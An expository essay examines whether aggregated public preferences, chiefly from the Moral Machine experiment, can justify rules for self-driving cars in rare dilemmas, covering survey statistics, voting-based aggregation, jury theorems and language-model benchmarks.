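# Can public preferences justify rules for AI decisions in rare dilemmas?

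## The dilemmas and what the public was asked

Autonomous machines can face emergencies in which every available action harms someone. The standard example is a self-driving car whose brakes fail as two elderly men and an elderly woman cross the road ahead against a "do not cross" signal. The car can stay on course and kill all three, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Which group dies depends on software that engineers finished long before the trip.

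Since the mid-2010s, researchers have put cases like this one to very large numbers of people, and some have proposed turning the answers into rules for the machine to follow. Their proposals raise an older question about whether a majority's preference for a decision makes that decision right. The same question applies to other systems that determine who is harmed or rescued, such as the programs that match donated kidneys to patients.

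An emergency of this sort is a *rare dilemma* if it also happens too seldom for anyone to learn a rule for it from experience. Engineers can study thousands of ordinary lane changes and see which ones went badly, but nobody has a comparable record of forced choices between two groups of people, or even a good estimate of how often they occur. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Moral Machine experiment* that this is because drivers who die in a crash cannot report whether they faced a dilemma, and those who survive may never have noticed one.

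Even rare dilemmas need a rule. A human driver improvises, but a car's software responds in a fraction of a second with nobody supervising, so its response has to be set beforehand. Leaving dilemmas unaddressed is also a choice, because a car that brakes in its lane whatever lies ahead is in effect following a rule to stay on course. Awad and colleagues conclude that people need to agree on the answer in advance, however seldom the case arises. They add that milder versions are common, since cars must also divide up risks of harm that may never occur. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in simulated traffic, reports that autonomous vehicles already operate in some American cities.

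### Preferences and how to combine them

A preference here is one person's ranking of the options. For example, Ana would rather the car stayed on course, while Ben would rather it swerved. A *preference profile* lists how each person in a group ranks the options, and *aggregation* means turning that list into one collective choice or ranking. The most familiar method is a show of hands. This is easy with two options and three people, but much harder with millions of options when most people have ranked only a few of them.

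A *stated preference* is what a person says they would choose, or want chosen, in a survey or a hypothetical case, as when someone tells an interviewer that cars should protect pedestrians. A *revealed preference* is what a person's actual choices, with real consequences, show they prefer, as when someone pays extra for a car that protects its passengers. The dilemmas are so rare that hardly anyone has revealed a preference about them, so what researchers know of public opinion on them comes almost entirely from stated preferences.

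Users' choices between pictures are stated preferences by the definitions above, because the choices didn't determine whether anyone lived or died. The wording in the literature can mislead. Awad and colleagues use "stated preferences" only for a set of sliders on which users rated the importance of each factor, and they sometimes describe the choices between pictures as preferences that the website revealed.

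### The Moral Machine experiment

By far the largest collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, an online "serious game" that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. By December 2017, about 2.3 million users from 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions in it. The game was eventually available in ten languages.

A session consisted of 13 scenarios. In each one, the user saw two pictures of a driverless car with failed brakes, one showing what would happen if it stayed on course and the other what would happen if it swerved. The user was asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. The deaths and the characters' identities were presented as certain. Users could not answer that the groups deserved equal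 treatment, and Bigman and Gray, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, attribute some of the results to this omission.

The designers wanted to measure how nine factors affected people's choices: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, lawful pedestrians against jaywalkers, higher social status against lower, fit people against large people, women against men, pedestrians against passengers, and staying on course against swerving. Twelve of the 13 scenarios varied species, number, age, status, fitness or sex, with two scenarios for each. In each, the software randomly set the other three factors: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth scenario was entirely random. Excluding that one, the scheme allows about 26 million distinct dilemmas,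 so a user was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

Within a family, the software built the two groups in matched pairs. The brake-failure case described at the start fits the scheme for age, because each elderly pedestrian has a younger counterpart of the same sex in the car, so the groups differ in age but not sex. For number, the software created two identical groups, then added one to four characters to one of them. This is good experimental practice because it isolates one factor at a time, but it also means the twelve structured scenarios never set one child against two pensioners. Conflicts between number and age, which a designer might want help with, could arise only in the one random scenario per session.

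Each user also made only about 17 decisions on average, out of millions of possible ones. Anyone who wants a full preference profile therefore has to estimate the missing rankings with a statistical model. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which presents a voting system built on these data, acknowledges that the result of aggregating its 1.3 million voters' actual preferences is unknown.

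### What the answers showed

Awad and colleagues summarised the decisions with a statistic called the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. It measures how much a feature changes the probability that respondents spare a group, averaged over all the other features and all respondents. For age it can be written

AMCE(young) = Σ [P(spare | young, r) − P(spare | old, r)] × P(r)

where r stands for everything else about the scenario, P(r) is how often that combination occurs, and the sum runs over all combinations. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that people spare the younger side 80% of the time when one person faces one person, and 70% of the time when five face five. The differences between young and old are then 0.60 and 0.40, and if the two kinds of scenario are equally common the AMCE is 0.50. The average is correct, though it describes neither kind of scenario exactly.

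The real figure for age was 0.49, meaning that respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the younger characters than the older ones. Every age scenario set a younger group against an older one, and respondents had to spare exactly one group, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Respondents therefore spared the younger group roughly 74.5% of the time and the older group 25.5%.

That number depends on the mix of scenarios more than its precision suggests. The team later added a few dilemmas with the same kind of character on both sides, such as young against young, where age cannot affect the decision, and left them out of the main results. The team estimated that including them with equal weight would have halved the effects of age, species, sex, fitness and status, left the effect of number unchanged, and increased the effects of legality, being a pedestrian and staying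 on course. An AMCE of 0.49 describes well how people answered this set of questions, but an engineer could not assume that the same value applies to a different set of emergencies.

The strongest preference was for sparing humans over pets, followed by sparing more lives and then sparing the young. Next came preferences for lawful pedestrians, people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers. The preference for staying on course was weakest, with an effect of only 0.06, which is surprisingly small given how much of the philosophical literature on trolley problems concerns the difference between killing and letting die. The result for status compares only homeless people with business executives, because the team dropped scenarios with doctors, criminals and pregnant women from that part of the analysis.

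The team also used the random scenarios to compare individual characters. In cases with a single character on one side, it measured how the probability of sparing that character differed from the probability of sparing an ordinary adult man or woman. The probability was 0.15 higher for a girl and 0.16 lower for a cat. Respondents most favoured the baby in a stroller, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they favoured the criminal less than the dog.

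The results held up under the team's checks. The effects were much the same whether a scenario came first or thirteenth in a session, and whether an outcome appeared on the left or the right of the screen. They were larger among users who opened the written descriptions, so if confusion about the icons had any effect, it probably weakened the measured preferences.

Other studies found similar preferences. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with text surveys and found that the number of victims mattered more than most other factors, followed by age and then sex, while a tendency towards inaction played only a minor part. Three of the people behind the Moral Machine, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, had already reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) that people morally preferred cars that sacrifice their passengers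 to save a greater number of pedestrians, even when respondents imagined themselves on board with their own child. These studies make it more credible that people answer such questions in this way, but because they also posed traffic dilemmas, they do not show how far the answers depend on the form of the question.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents each, computing nine AMCEs for each country. These nine numbers form a *preference vector*, a list of weights for how much each feature of an outcome counts. The team rescaled the factors so that all nine had the same spread across countries, then applied a clustering algorithm, which starts with each country in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. This produced three large clusters.

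The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster contains Far Eastern countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French influence. Language does not seem to explain the grouping, because the same clusters appeared when the team looked only at users who had relied on the pictures.

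The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and moderately preferred sparing the lawful over the unlawful.

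The clusters are based on rescaled scores, which show where a country stands relative to others, so a low rank can be mistaken for an opposite opinion. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) checked the raw country figures. In all 130 countries, respondents on average preferred to spare the many, the young and those of higher status, though the strength of these preferences varied. Japan had the weakest preference for sparing more people, which puts it at zero on the scale the project's website displays. Its underlying AMCE was still 0.374, meaning that respondents in Japan spared the larger group about 69% of the time.

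The strength of a preference correlated with other facts about a country. Respondents from individualistic cultures put more weight on numbers, and those from collectivistic cultures put less weight on youth. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. Where incomes were more unequal, respondents treated the executive and the homeless person more unequally. Awad and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that the answers reflect something real about each society, which seems fair. They also acknowledge an uncomfortable possible explanation for the link with inequality, that people may have absorbed the unequal treatment they see every day and expressed it as a moral preference.

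### Who answered

After a session, users could fill in an optional survey about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. The analysis of individual differences uses data from the 492,921 people who did. None of the six characteristics made a sizeable difference to any of the nine preferences, and none split respondents into groups with opposite preferences. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, though the preference was stronger among women.

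All of these people had chosen to visit the site. About 70% of those who gave their details were men, and most respondents had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To estimate how much this mattered in the United States, Awad and colleagues sorted American respondents into cells by age, sex, income and education, and weighted each cell to match its share of the population in census data. The effects kept their direction and order, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. The correction assumes that people who visited the site think like people of the same age, sex, income and education who did not, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption.

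There is also no neutral way to combine the countries' results. The worldwide figures weight each country by the number of people who happened to visit from it. Giving every country the same weight would make Luxembourg count for as much as India, while weighting by population would let a few large countries dominate. The supplement to the study describes all three schemes as justifiable and open to criticism. Any claim about what "the world" prefers therefore depends on a choice about representation that the data cannot settle.

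### Predicting, winning acceptance and justifying

People put data like these to several uses, and an argument that works for one of them can fail for another.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, sought to predict opinion using the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their basic model gives each type of character a value, adds up the values on each side, applies penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and converts the difference into a probability that people will spare one side. They compared it with a neural network, a more flexible model with over three thousand adjustable parameters, and used the network's better predictions to identify what the basic model was missing. They judged both models by how well they predicted decisions held back from training,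 which does not test whether those decisions were good.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compares AI systems that produce text with the survey's human respondents. He put the dilemmas to 75 configurations of such models, computed nine AMCEs for each, and measured their distance from the human averages. A tenfold increase in model size reduced that distance by about 21%. This trend shows closer agreement with an average of survey answers, most of them from Western countries. That is a narrower result than the paper's description of it as the emergence of more reliable moral judgment, and Takemoto acknowledges that the average is not a universal moral standard.

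Companies and governments have a more practical interest in public preferences, because they want people to accept a rule. Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should resolve dilemmas, their work would be useless if the public rejected the solution and refused to buy the cars or share the road with them. Germany's official 2017 guidelines, for instance, forbid distinctions by age. Without calling this wrong, Awad and colleagues warn that a government with such a rule must explain it and be ready for the backlash when a car sacrifices children. For this purpose it makes no difference whether the public's view is wise, since opposition based on prejudice can defeat a policy as easily as opposition based on principle.

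Justifying a rule means giving a reason why it is right, or at least why it is legitimate to impose it on people who may die under it. The preference for sparing executives over homeless people shows how different this is from the other two aims. The preference is a clear finding that would help predict future answers, and a manufacturer might learn something about its customers from it. But hardly anyone would accept it as a reason to program a car to hit the homeless person, and "The Moral Machine Experiment" states in its supplement that it does not endorse valuing some humans above others.

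They are less settled on the general question. They write that public preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy, but a few paragraphs later they look forward to a community deciding what is right and machines following its moral preferences without error. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to this more ambitious idea. Preferences are facts about people, and they may rest on personal desire or prejudice as easily as on a concern for equality or justice. Adding them up produces another fact. Going directly from that fact to what a machine ought to do commits the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of drawing a conclusion about what should be from premises that only describe what is.

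The objection is sound, but it does not show that preferences are irrelevant. An election result is also a fact about what people want, and most of us think it gives the winner some right to govern because we accept a further principle about who is entitled to decide and by what procedure. A rule for the car with failed brakes would need a similar principle to explain why the answers of 2.3 million self-selected visitors to a website, or of a better sample, should have any authority over the three elderly pedestrians in the car's path.

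## The case for letting aggregated votes decide

One argument for giving the public's preferences authority is that nothing better is available. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, some of whom helped design the Moral Machine, defend this view in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. Philosophers have argued for centuries about which moral principles are correct, and nobody has stated the principles precisely enough for a computer to apply them, but the car with failed brakes must still do something. The group argues that if the true principles are out of reach, designers should use the closest approximation that society can agree on, and that adding up people's opinions is a way to find one even when they disagree.

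The proposal would apply the public's vote only when every technical means of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law has not settled what to do. A car that can stop in time stops. If the law forbids mounting the pavement, the car stays off it, whatever the public would prefer. Somebody's judgment will decide the remaining cases anyway, and a defender of the proposal can fairly ask why it should be the judgment of a few engineers at a car company.

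Voting also has the practical advantage of always returning an answer. Designers can therefore add moral and legal principles one at a time, as people agree on them, and let the vote decide everything else. A rulebook without this fallback has to be complete before it can be used in a car. Freedman and colleagues gave public opinion a similar role in kidney exchange, where patients with incompatible donors swap donors. As Noothigattu and colleagues describe it, the program first looks for the matches that help the most patients. It uses public opinion only to break ties between sets of matches, applying weights learned from 289 online workers' comparisons of eight simplified types of patient.

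It is less clear that the system Noothigattu's group built for cars limits the vote to its proper role. The system considers whether pedestrians are crossing legally, but other features can outweigh this. Those features include sex and profession. The last-resort condition limits when a car consults the vote, but not what voters may count in someone's favour. The group accepts that people may object to such features and describes adding ethical and legal principles as the most important next step.

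### From comparisons to a decision

In the first of the method's four steps, the group collected 18,254,285 choices between outcomes by 1,303,778 users of the Moral Machine, about 14 per person, and described each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty of these count the characters of each type, such as men, girls, female doctors and dogs. The others record the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

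Second, a computer estimates each voter's preference vector. Write β for the voter's weights and x for the features of an option. The option's score for that voter is β·x, which means each feature multiplied by its weight, all added together. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model treats a voter's attitude to an option at any moment as the score plus random noise, which follows a bell curve with a variance of ½. The voter picks whichever option comes out higher at the time. It follows that

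P(voter chooses x over y) = Φ(β·x − β·y)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives the leader 84%. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone and the statistician Frederick Mosteller, who developed it for comparisons between pairs of things. To fit it, the computer looks for the weights that make the voter's recorded answers most probable. If the voter chose xⱼ over zⱼ in comparison j, that means maximising the sum of log Φ(β·(xⱼ − zⱼ)) over all the comparisons.

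Third, the system averages everyone's weights into a single vector, β̄ = (β₁ + … + β_N)/N. It does this in advance because a car with failed brakes has no time to run more than a million separate models. The group proves that no other single set of weights comes closer to the average of the voters' utilities, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions.

Fourth, in the emergency itself, the car calculates β̄·x for each option open to it and takes the option with the highest score.

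Suppose there are three voters, and each option has three features: the number of lives spared, the number of children among them, and whether the spared group was crossing unlawfully (1 if so, 0 if not). The car can spare either three adults crossing lawfully or two children crossing unlawfully.

| Voter | Lives | Children | Unlawful crossing | Score for the three adults | Score for the two children |
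|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Carla | 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Ana cares only about numbers, Ben cares mostly about children, and Carla penalises jaywalkers heavily. With their weights averaged, the adults score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the children score 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 − 0.4 = 1.4, so the car spares the adults. A majority vote would give the same result, since Ana and Carla both favour the adults.

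The two methods can come apart. If Ben's weight for children were 1.2 instead of 1, the mean weight would rise to about 0.47 and the children would score 1.53. The car would now spare the children, although Ana and Carla still outnumber Ben and have not changed their minds. Averaging weights takes account of how strongly each voter's model leans as well as which way, and whether that treats minorities fairly is a question that Feffer, Heidari and Lipton take up in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*

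### Why the voting rule stops mattering

Anyone who wants votes to decide has to say how to count them. Plurality voting picks the option that the most voters rank first. The Borda count awards points by rank, so with five options a first place earns four points, a second place three, and a last place none. Different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, so a critic could reasonably complain that the designer settled who died by choosing the rule years earlier.

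The main theorem in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* meets this complaint for preferences of the kind the model generates. It relies on a relation between options called *swap-dominance*. Let π(σ) be the share of voters who hold the ranking σ, and let σᵃᵇ be the same ranking with options a and b exchanged. Then a swap-dominates b if

π(σ) ≥ π(σᵃᵇ) for every ranking σ that places a above b.

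With three options, this means at least as many people rank them a-b-c as b-a-c, at least as many rank them a-c-b as b-c-a, and at least as many rank them c-a-b as c-b-a. This is a very strong kind of superiority, and options in an ordinary election will often lack it.

Now take any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes a winning option lose because somebody ranked it higher. If one option swap-dominates all the others, it must win under that rule or at least tie for first place. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model the option with the highest average score always swap-dominates the rest. So, in symbols,

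if a has the highest β̄·x among the available options A, then a ∈ f(Π(A))

where Π(A) is the collection of rankings that the averaged model generates for those options and f gives the set of winners. Plurality, the Borda count and most other familiar rules satisfy the three conditions. The car can skip the election and look for the highest score.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a swap-dominates b, but b wins and a does not. Wherever more people hold a ranking with a above b than hold the same ranking with a and b exchanged, we switch a and b on the surplus ballots. This only moves b up and a down, so b must still win and a must still lose. But each ranking in such a pair now has the share of ballots the other had before, so the new set of ballots is identical to the old one with the names a and b exchanged. A rule that treats options alike would then have to make a win, which contradicts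 the earlier conclusion that a must lose.

A related result is that, under the averaged model, the Borda winner stays the same from one emergency to the next if only losing options become unavailable, because an option's score depends only on its own features. The winner can change when the Borda count is applied directly to voters' rankings. Suppose half the voters rank five options x-u-v-y-w and the other half rank them y-w-x-u-v. Option x wins, with an average of 3 points to y's 2.5. If u and v turn out to be impossible, the same voters' rankings of the remaining three options give x an average of 1 point and y 1.5, so y wins. It would be hard to defend a car that hit different people because two manoeuvres it was never going to choose had become unavailable.

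The voting rules agree because of how the model represents voters, and they may disagree when applied to real voters' preferences. Once the system has averaged the weights, it represents society as one set of opinions with random noise around it. If half the people in a country care only about the number of lives and half care only about children, the averaged model describes everybody as caring moderately about both. Because the theorem applies only to preferences modeled this way, it doesn't conflict with Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of ranking three or more options can satisfy a few modest conditions for every possible set of voter preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models would represent voters more accurately, but they acknowledge that their theorem would not cover it.

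In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) obtain similar results from two weaker relations. In the first, a beats b if at least as many voters rank a above b as the reverse. In the second, a beats b if, for every number j, at least as many voters place a in their top j as place b there. When preferences can take any form, the first relation can produce cycles (a beats b, b beats c, c beats a) and the second can leave some pairs undecided. If the preferences come from a suitable statistical model, both problems disappear and many well-known rules select the same winner.

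Fioravanti and colleagues argue that this helps a designer who has to justify a car's decisions, because the designer can cite the good properties of all these rules as reasons. Equal treatment of voters is a reason to trust a count, but it doesn't give the family of a dead pedestrian a reason to accept that the matter should have been decided by vote.

### What the test checked

The group ran its system on the Moral Machine data and compared it with a slower method that skips the averaging. The slower method repeatedly picks a voter at random and draws a ranking from that voter's fitted model, then applies the Borda count to all the rankings. Across 3,000 test cases, the two methods chose the same winner 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten.

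These impressive figures concern only the third step. They show that replacing 1.3 million fitted models with a single average changes few decisions. The version of the example in which Ben's weight for children is 1.2 would fail this test, because the averaged weights favour the children while rankings drawn from the three separate models favour the adults about 57% of the time. Such cases are evidently uncommon in the Moral Machine data.

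But both methods start from the same fitted models, so if those models misdescribe the voters, the methods can agree in every case and still be wrong about what the voters want. Since the real voters' full rankings are unknown, the group tested the fitting on simulated voters, whose true weights it knew. With 20 voters, ten features and five options, 30 comparisons per voter were enough to find the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4%. With 20 features, which is closer to the real system's 23, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%.

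The real users supplied about 14 comparisons each, less than half the smaller number in those figures. The simulated voters also chose exactly as the Thurstone–Mosteller model assumes, with fixed weights and normally distributed noise, and real people may not.

A person's 14 answers are too few to determine 23 weights. Unless the comparisons overlap heavily, some set of weights will agree with all 14 answers, and multiplying those weights by ten will make the answers look even more probable. No set of weights is then the best fit, so choosing one requires a further assumption.

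Kim and colleagues, whose work the group cites, assume that individual weights come from a common distribution, so everyone's answers help to estimate each person's model. This improved predictions of how people would choose. It also pulls the model of a person who has given few answers towards the rest of the population, which is sensible for prediction but awkward if the model is supposed to cast that person's vote. Collecting more answers from each person is the better remedy. In a food-donation project that used the same method, voters answered as many as 100 questions, and their models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

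None of these tests could measure whether the car's decision was good. If most users had been prejudiced, the system would have reproduced the prejudice and agreed with the Borda count just as often. A critic quoted in the online magazine The Outline observed that the method produces an AI that is ethical or unethical in the way that large numbers of people are.

### Whether individual errors cancel

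Defenders reply that a large group may be wiser than its members. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggest letting models of many people's moral values vote. This responds to the worry that a machine trained on human judgments could never be morally better than humans. They argue that combining many people's views might produce something better than any one person's, because individuals' idiosyncratic mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate". For example, one person is too hard on jaywalkers after a near miss, another is too lenient because he often jaywalks, and the average of their views is closer to the truth than either. Noothigattu and colleagues likewise expect much of the noise from careless or ill-informed answers to cancel out.

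The mathematical basis for this hope is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of people vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each has the same probability p of voting correctly, and their votes are independent, meaning that one person's being right tells us nothing about whether another is. The probability that the majority is correct is then

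P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If p is above one-half, this probability rises as the group grows and approaches 1. With 1,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, barely better than a coin, the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 such voters it is right about 98% of the time.

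By the same formula, if each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority becomes less reliable as the number of voters grows. A majority of 1,001 voters is right about 26% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 2%. With over a million voters, the majority would be all but certain to be wrong, whereas it would be all but certain to be right if each voter were right 51% of the time. The result depends on that two-point difference, and nobody has measured how often Moral Machine users find the morally correct answer.

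People may well be right about moral questions more often than not, since most moral questions are easy. But competence varies with the kind of question, as Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), and people who do well over a broad range of problems can do worse than chance on a narrow class of confusing ones. The last-resort condition gives the public just such a class, the cases that the law and agreed principles have failed to settle. It is somewhat hard to argue that centuries of expert reflection have not found the answers but that visitors to a website can do better than chance. A defender could fairly reply that ethicists disagree about theories far more than about cases, but the cases everyone agrees on don't need a vote.

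Condorcet's theorem also concerns a count of votes, whereas the system averages weights. The matching result for averages requires that individual estimates be correct on average, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out. Dietrich and Spiekermann regard this condition as both essential and suspicious. Suppose the correct weight for social status is zero, but people's actual weights scatter around 0.3 because most of them have absorbed some contempt for the homeless. Averaging a million of these weights gives almost exactly 0.3, because averaging removes the scatter but not the shared bias. Conitzer and colleagues specified that *idiosyncratic* mistakes cancel out, and the preference for executives over homeless people that Awad and colleagues found is hard to describe as idiosyncratic.

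Independence fails for a similar reason. Votes with common causes can be statistically related even if the voters don't influence one another. Moral Machine users mostly answered alone, but they saw the same icons, faced the same forced choice between two groups, and in many cases grew up with the same stereotypes. When one of these influences misleads one person, it probably misleads others too.

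Suppose, for illustration, that in 70% of dilemmas the shared influences are helpful and each person has a 60% chance of being right, while in the other 30% they are misleading and the chance is 40%. The majority in a very large group would nearly always be right in the first set of dilemmas and nearly always wrong in the second, so it would be right about 70% of the time, and adding voters could not improve on that. Each person would be right 54% of the time overall, and naively applying Condorcet's theorem to that average would wrongly imply that the majority is almost always right.

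The jury argument still holds in a weaker form, since the majority is right 70% of the time and each person only 54%. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend a theorem in which larger groups are more reliable but never infallible. It requires that helpful circumstances be at least as common as equally misleading ones. If the proportions in the example were reversed, each person would be right 46% of the time and the majority only 30%, so consulting more people would make the decision worse.

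The theorems assume that there is a correct answer, fixed before the vote and independent of its result. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this does not require moral facts that exist independently of human beings. The correct answer could depend on norms that a society constructed for itself before the vote.

Schamberger is more pessimistic in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*. He argues that the jury theorem's conditions fail whether moral truth is independent of opinion, rests on convention, or consists in what the majority thinks. The last possibility would appeal to many supporters of a voting system, but it makes the theorem irrelevant. If the right answer is whatever most people prefer, a minority voter has not made a mistake that the majority could correct, and the only possible errors are in measuring people's preferences.

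Supporters who believe in an independent right answer also have no way to check whether voters find it more often than chance would. Later evidence can sometimes show that a court convicted the wrong person, so in principle we can learn how reliable juries are, but no later evidence can show that the car should have spared the children. Checking the voters would require knowing the true principles, and the case for voting starts from the premise that those are unavailable.

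The case could rest on fairness rather than wisdom, on the grounds that people who must live with a rule are entitled to an equal say in it, whether or not they are likely to be right. This argument is stronger than the one from the jury theorem, but it only supports a vote among the people the rule will govern, not among a website's self-selected visitors.

### Language models measured against the same answers

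Takemoto's comparison of language models with the survey's average answers is part of a wider effort to use the Moral Machine data as a benchmark. No car has to be programmed to follow the result, but the human average is still the standard of comparison.

In the largest early comparison, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) tested 52 models. Larger models tended to be closer to the human averages, but newer versions of a model were not reliably closer than older ones. GPT-3.5's preference for lawful pedestrians fell from 0.7 in the March 2023 version to about zero in later versions, while the human value was roughly 0.4. In the later study, Takemoto also found that models that reason at length before answering were closer to the human averages, especially if they were small.

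Many models showed the same preferences as people, but more strongly, a pattern the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also highlights. GPT-4's AMCE for sparing more lives was above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for humans. This means that GPT-4 spared the larger of two groups at least 95% of the time, while people did so about 80% of the time.

Whether this is a defect depends on the model's purpose. A model meant to predict human answers should match the 80%. But a voting system that always picks the highest-scoring option also turns a large majority into a near certainty. A language model that sided with the majority in every dilemma would therefore score badly on this measure. This makes closeness to the human averages a poor test of whether a model would carry out the public's decisions, which is a separate question from whether it should.

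Some researchers give public preferences a smaller role. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) treats the human answers as a description of what people chose and leaves it to developers to avoid perpetuating harmful or parochial preferences. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used human answers only for comparison. They trained one version of a model on self-interested preferences and another on preferences based on the Kantian idea of acting as everyone should act, both taken from economic theory and stated explicitly. Both versions favoured saving more lives, but the self-interested one became less willing to buy a car that would do so if family members were on board.

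A model's average answers may also not describe any preferences it has. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories in which somebody violated a moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. They used 12 sets of stories, with six levels of severity and two orders for each pair, and the models answered without reasoning first. Only 36 of the 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking of the principles even loosely. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking or whether the choices fitted one at all. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers across the 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have an orderly ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate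 sets.

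## The case for consulting the public without being bound by it

The researchers who built the Moral Machine have mostly offered its results to policymakers as information rather than instructions. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agree with their critics that policy experts should settle ethical trade-offs, not a referendum. But they want the experts to know what the public thinks, so that the experts can prepare for opposition when they overrule public preferences and use those preferences to break the tie when they cannot agree among themselves.

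A member of the team writes more bluntly in Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass* that the preferences are "not meant to instruct" programmers or regulators, and calls the preference for sparing higher-status people troubling.

On this view, public preferences constrain policy, because a rule that people refuse to live with will fail. What many people think about a case may also be evidence of what is right.

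### Rules that people will accept

A regulator who is certain that the public is wrong about dilemmas still has a reason to care what it thinks, because public anger could delay self-driving cars, which may prevent a great many ordinary accidents. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Moral Machine* page suggests that wide adoption may depend on first understanding what undermines people's trust. Suppose, hypothetically, that the cars would save 1,000 lives a year in some country, and that the best rule for dilemmas would save two more. If that rule caused enough anger to delay the cars by a month, about 83 people would die whom the cars would have saved, which is more than the rule would save in 40 years.

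How much anger a rule would cause probably varies from place to place. The Behavioral Scientist article describes a hypothetical design that makes passengers safer at the expense of jaywalkers, and predicts that approval would depend on how strong the rule of law is in each country. Awad and colleagues also tested whether asking about dilemmas puts people off the technology, and report no statistical evidence that it does. That is reassuring about surveys, but it is weak evidence of how people would react to a real death under a rule they disliked.

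The acceptance argument gives people influence in proportion to their power to obstruct. Customers can refuse to buy a car, but pedestrians cannot easily refuse to share the road with it, and a homeless pedestrian has less influence over manufacturers and regulators than an executive does. A company that thought only about acceptance could please its customers in ways that harm everyone else.

The argument also doesn't determine whether a government should respond to opposition by changing the rule, defending it, or imposing it. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane give public opinion a good deal of weight, but they think the state may offer incentives or even use coercion if people are reluctant to buy the more ethical car.

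### Testing preferences against ethical theories

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021), Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane treat public preferences as evidence, but only after a good deal of processing. They reach this position by rejecting two simpler ones.

One option is to program the strongest preferences. The original Moral Machine paper identified the three strongest (for humans, for more lives and for the young) as possible building blocks for machine ethics. Savulescu and colleagues reply that strength is the wrong test. In the Eastern cluster, the preference for the young was weaker than the preference for the lawful, and in the Southern cluster, the preference for high status was nearly as strong as the one for the young. A cut-off based on strength could therefore include status in some regions and exclude it in others.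 Many people would probably also favour their own ethnic group if asked, and no amount of public support would make that an acceptable rule.

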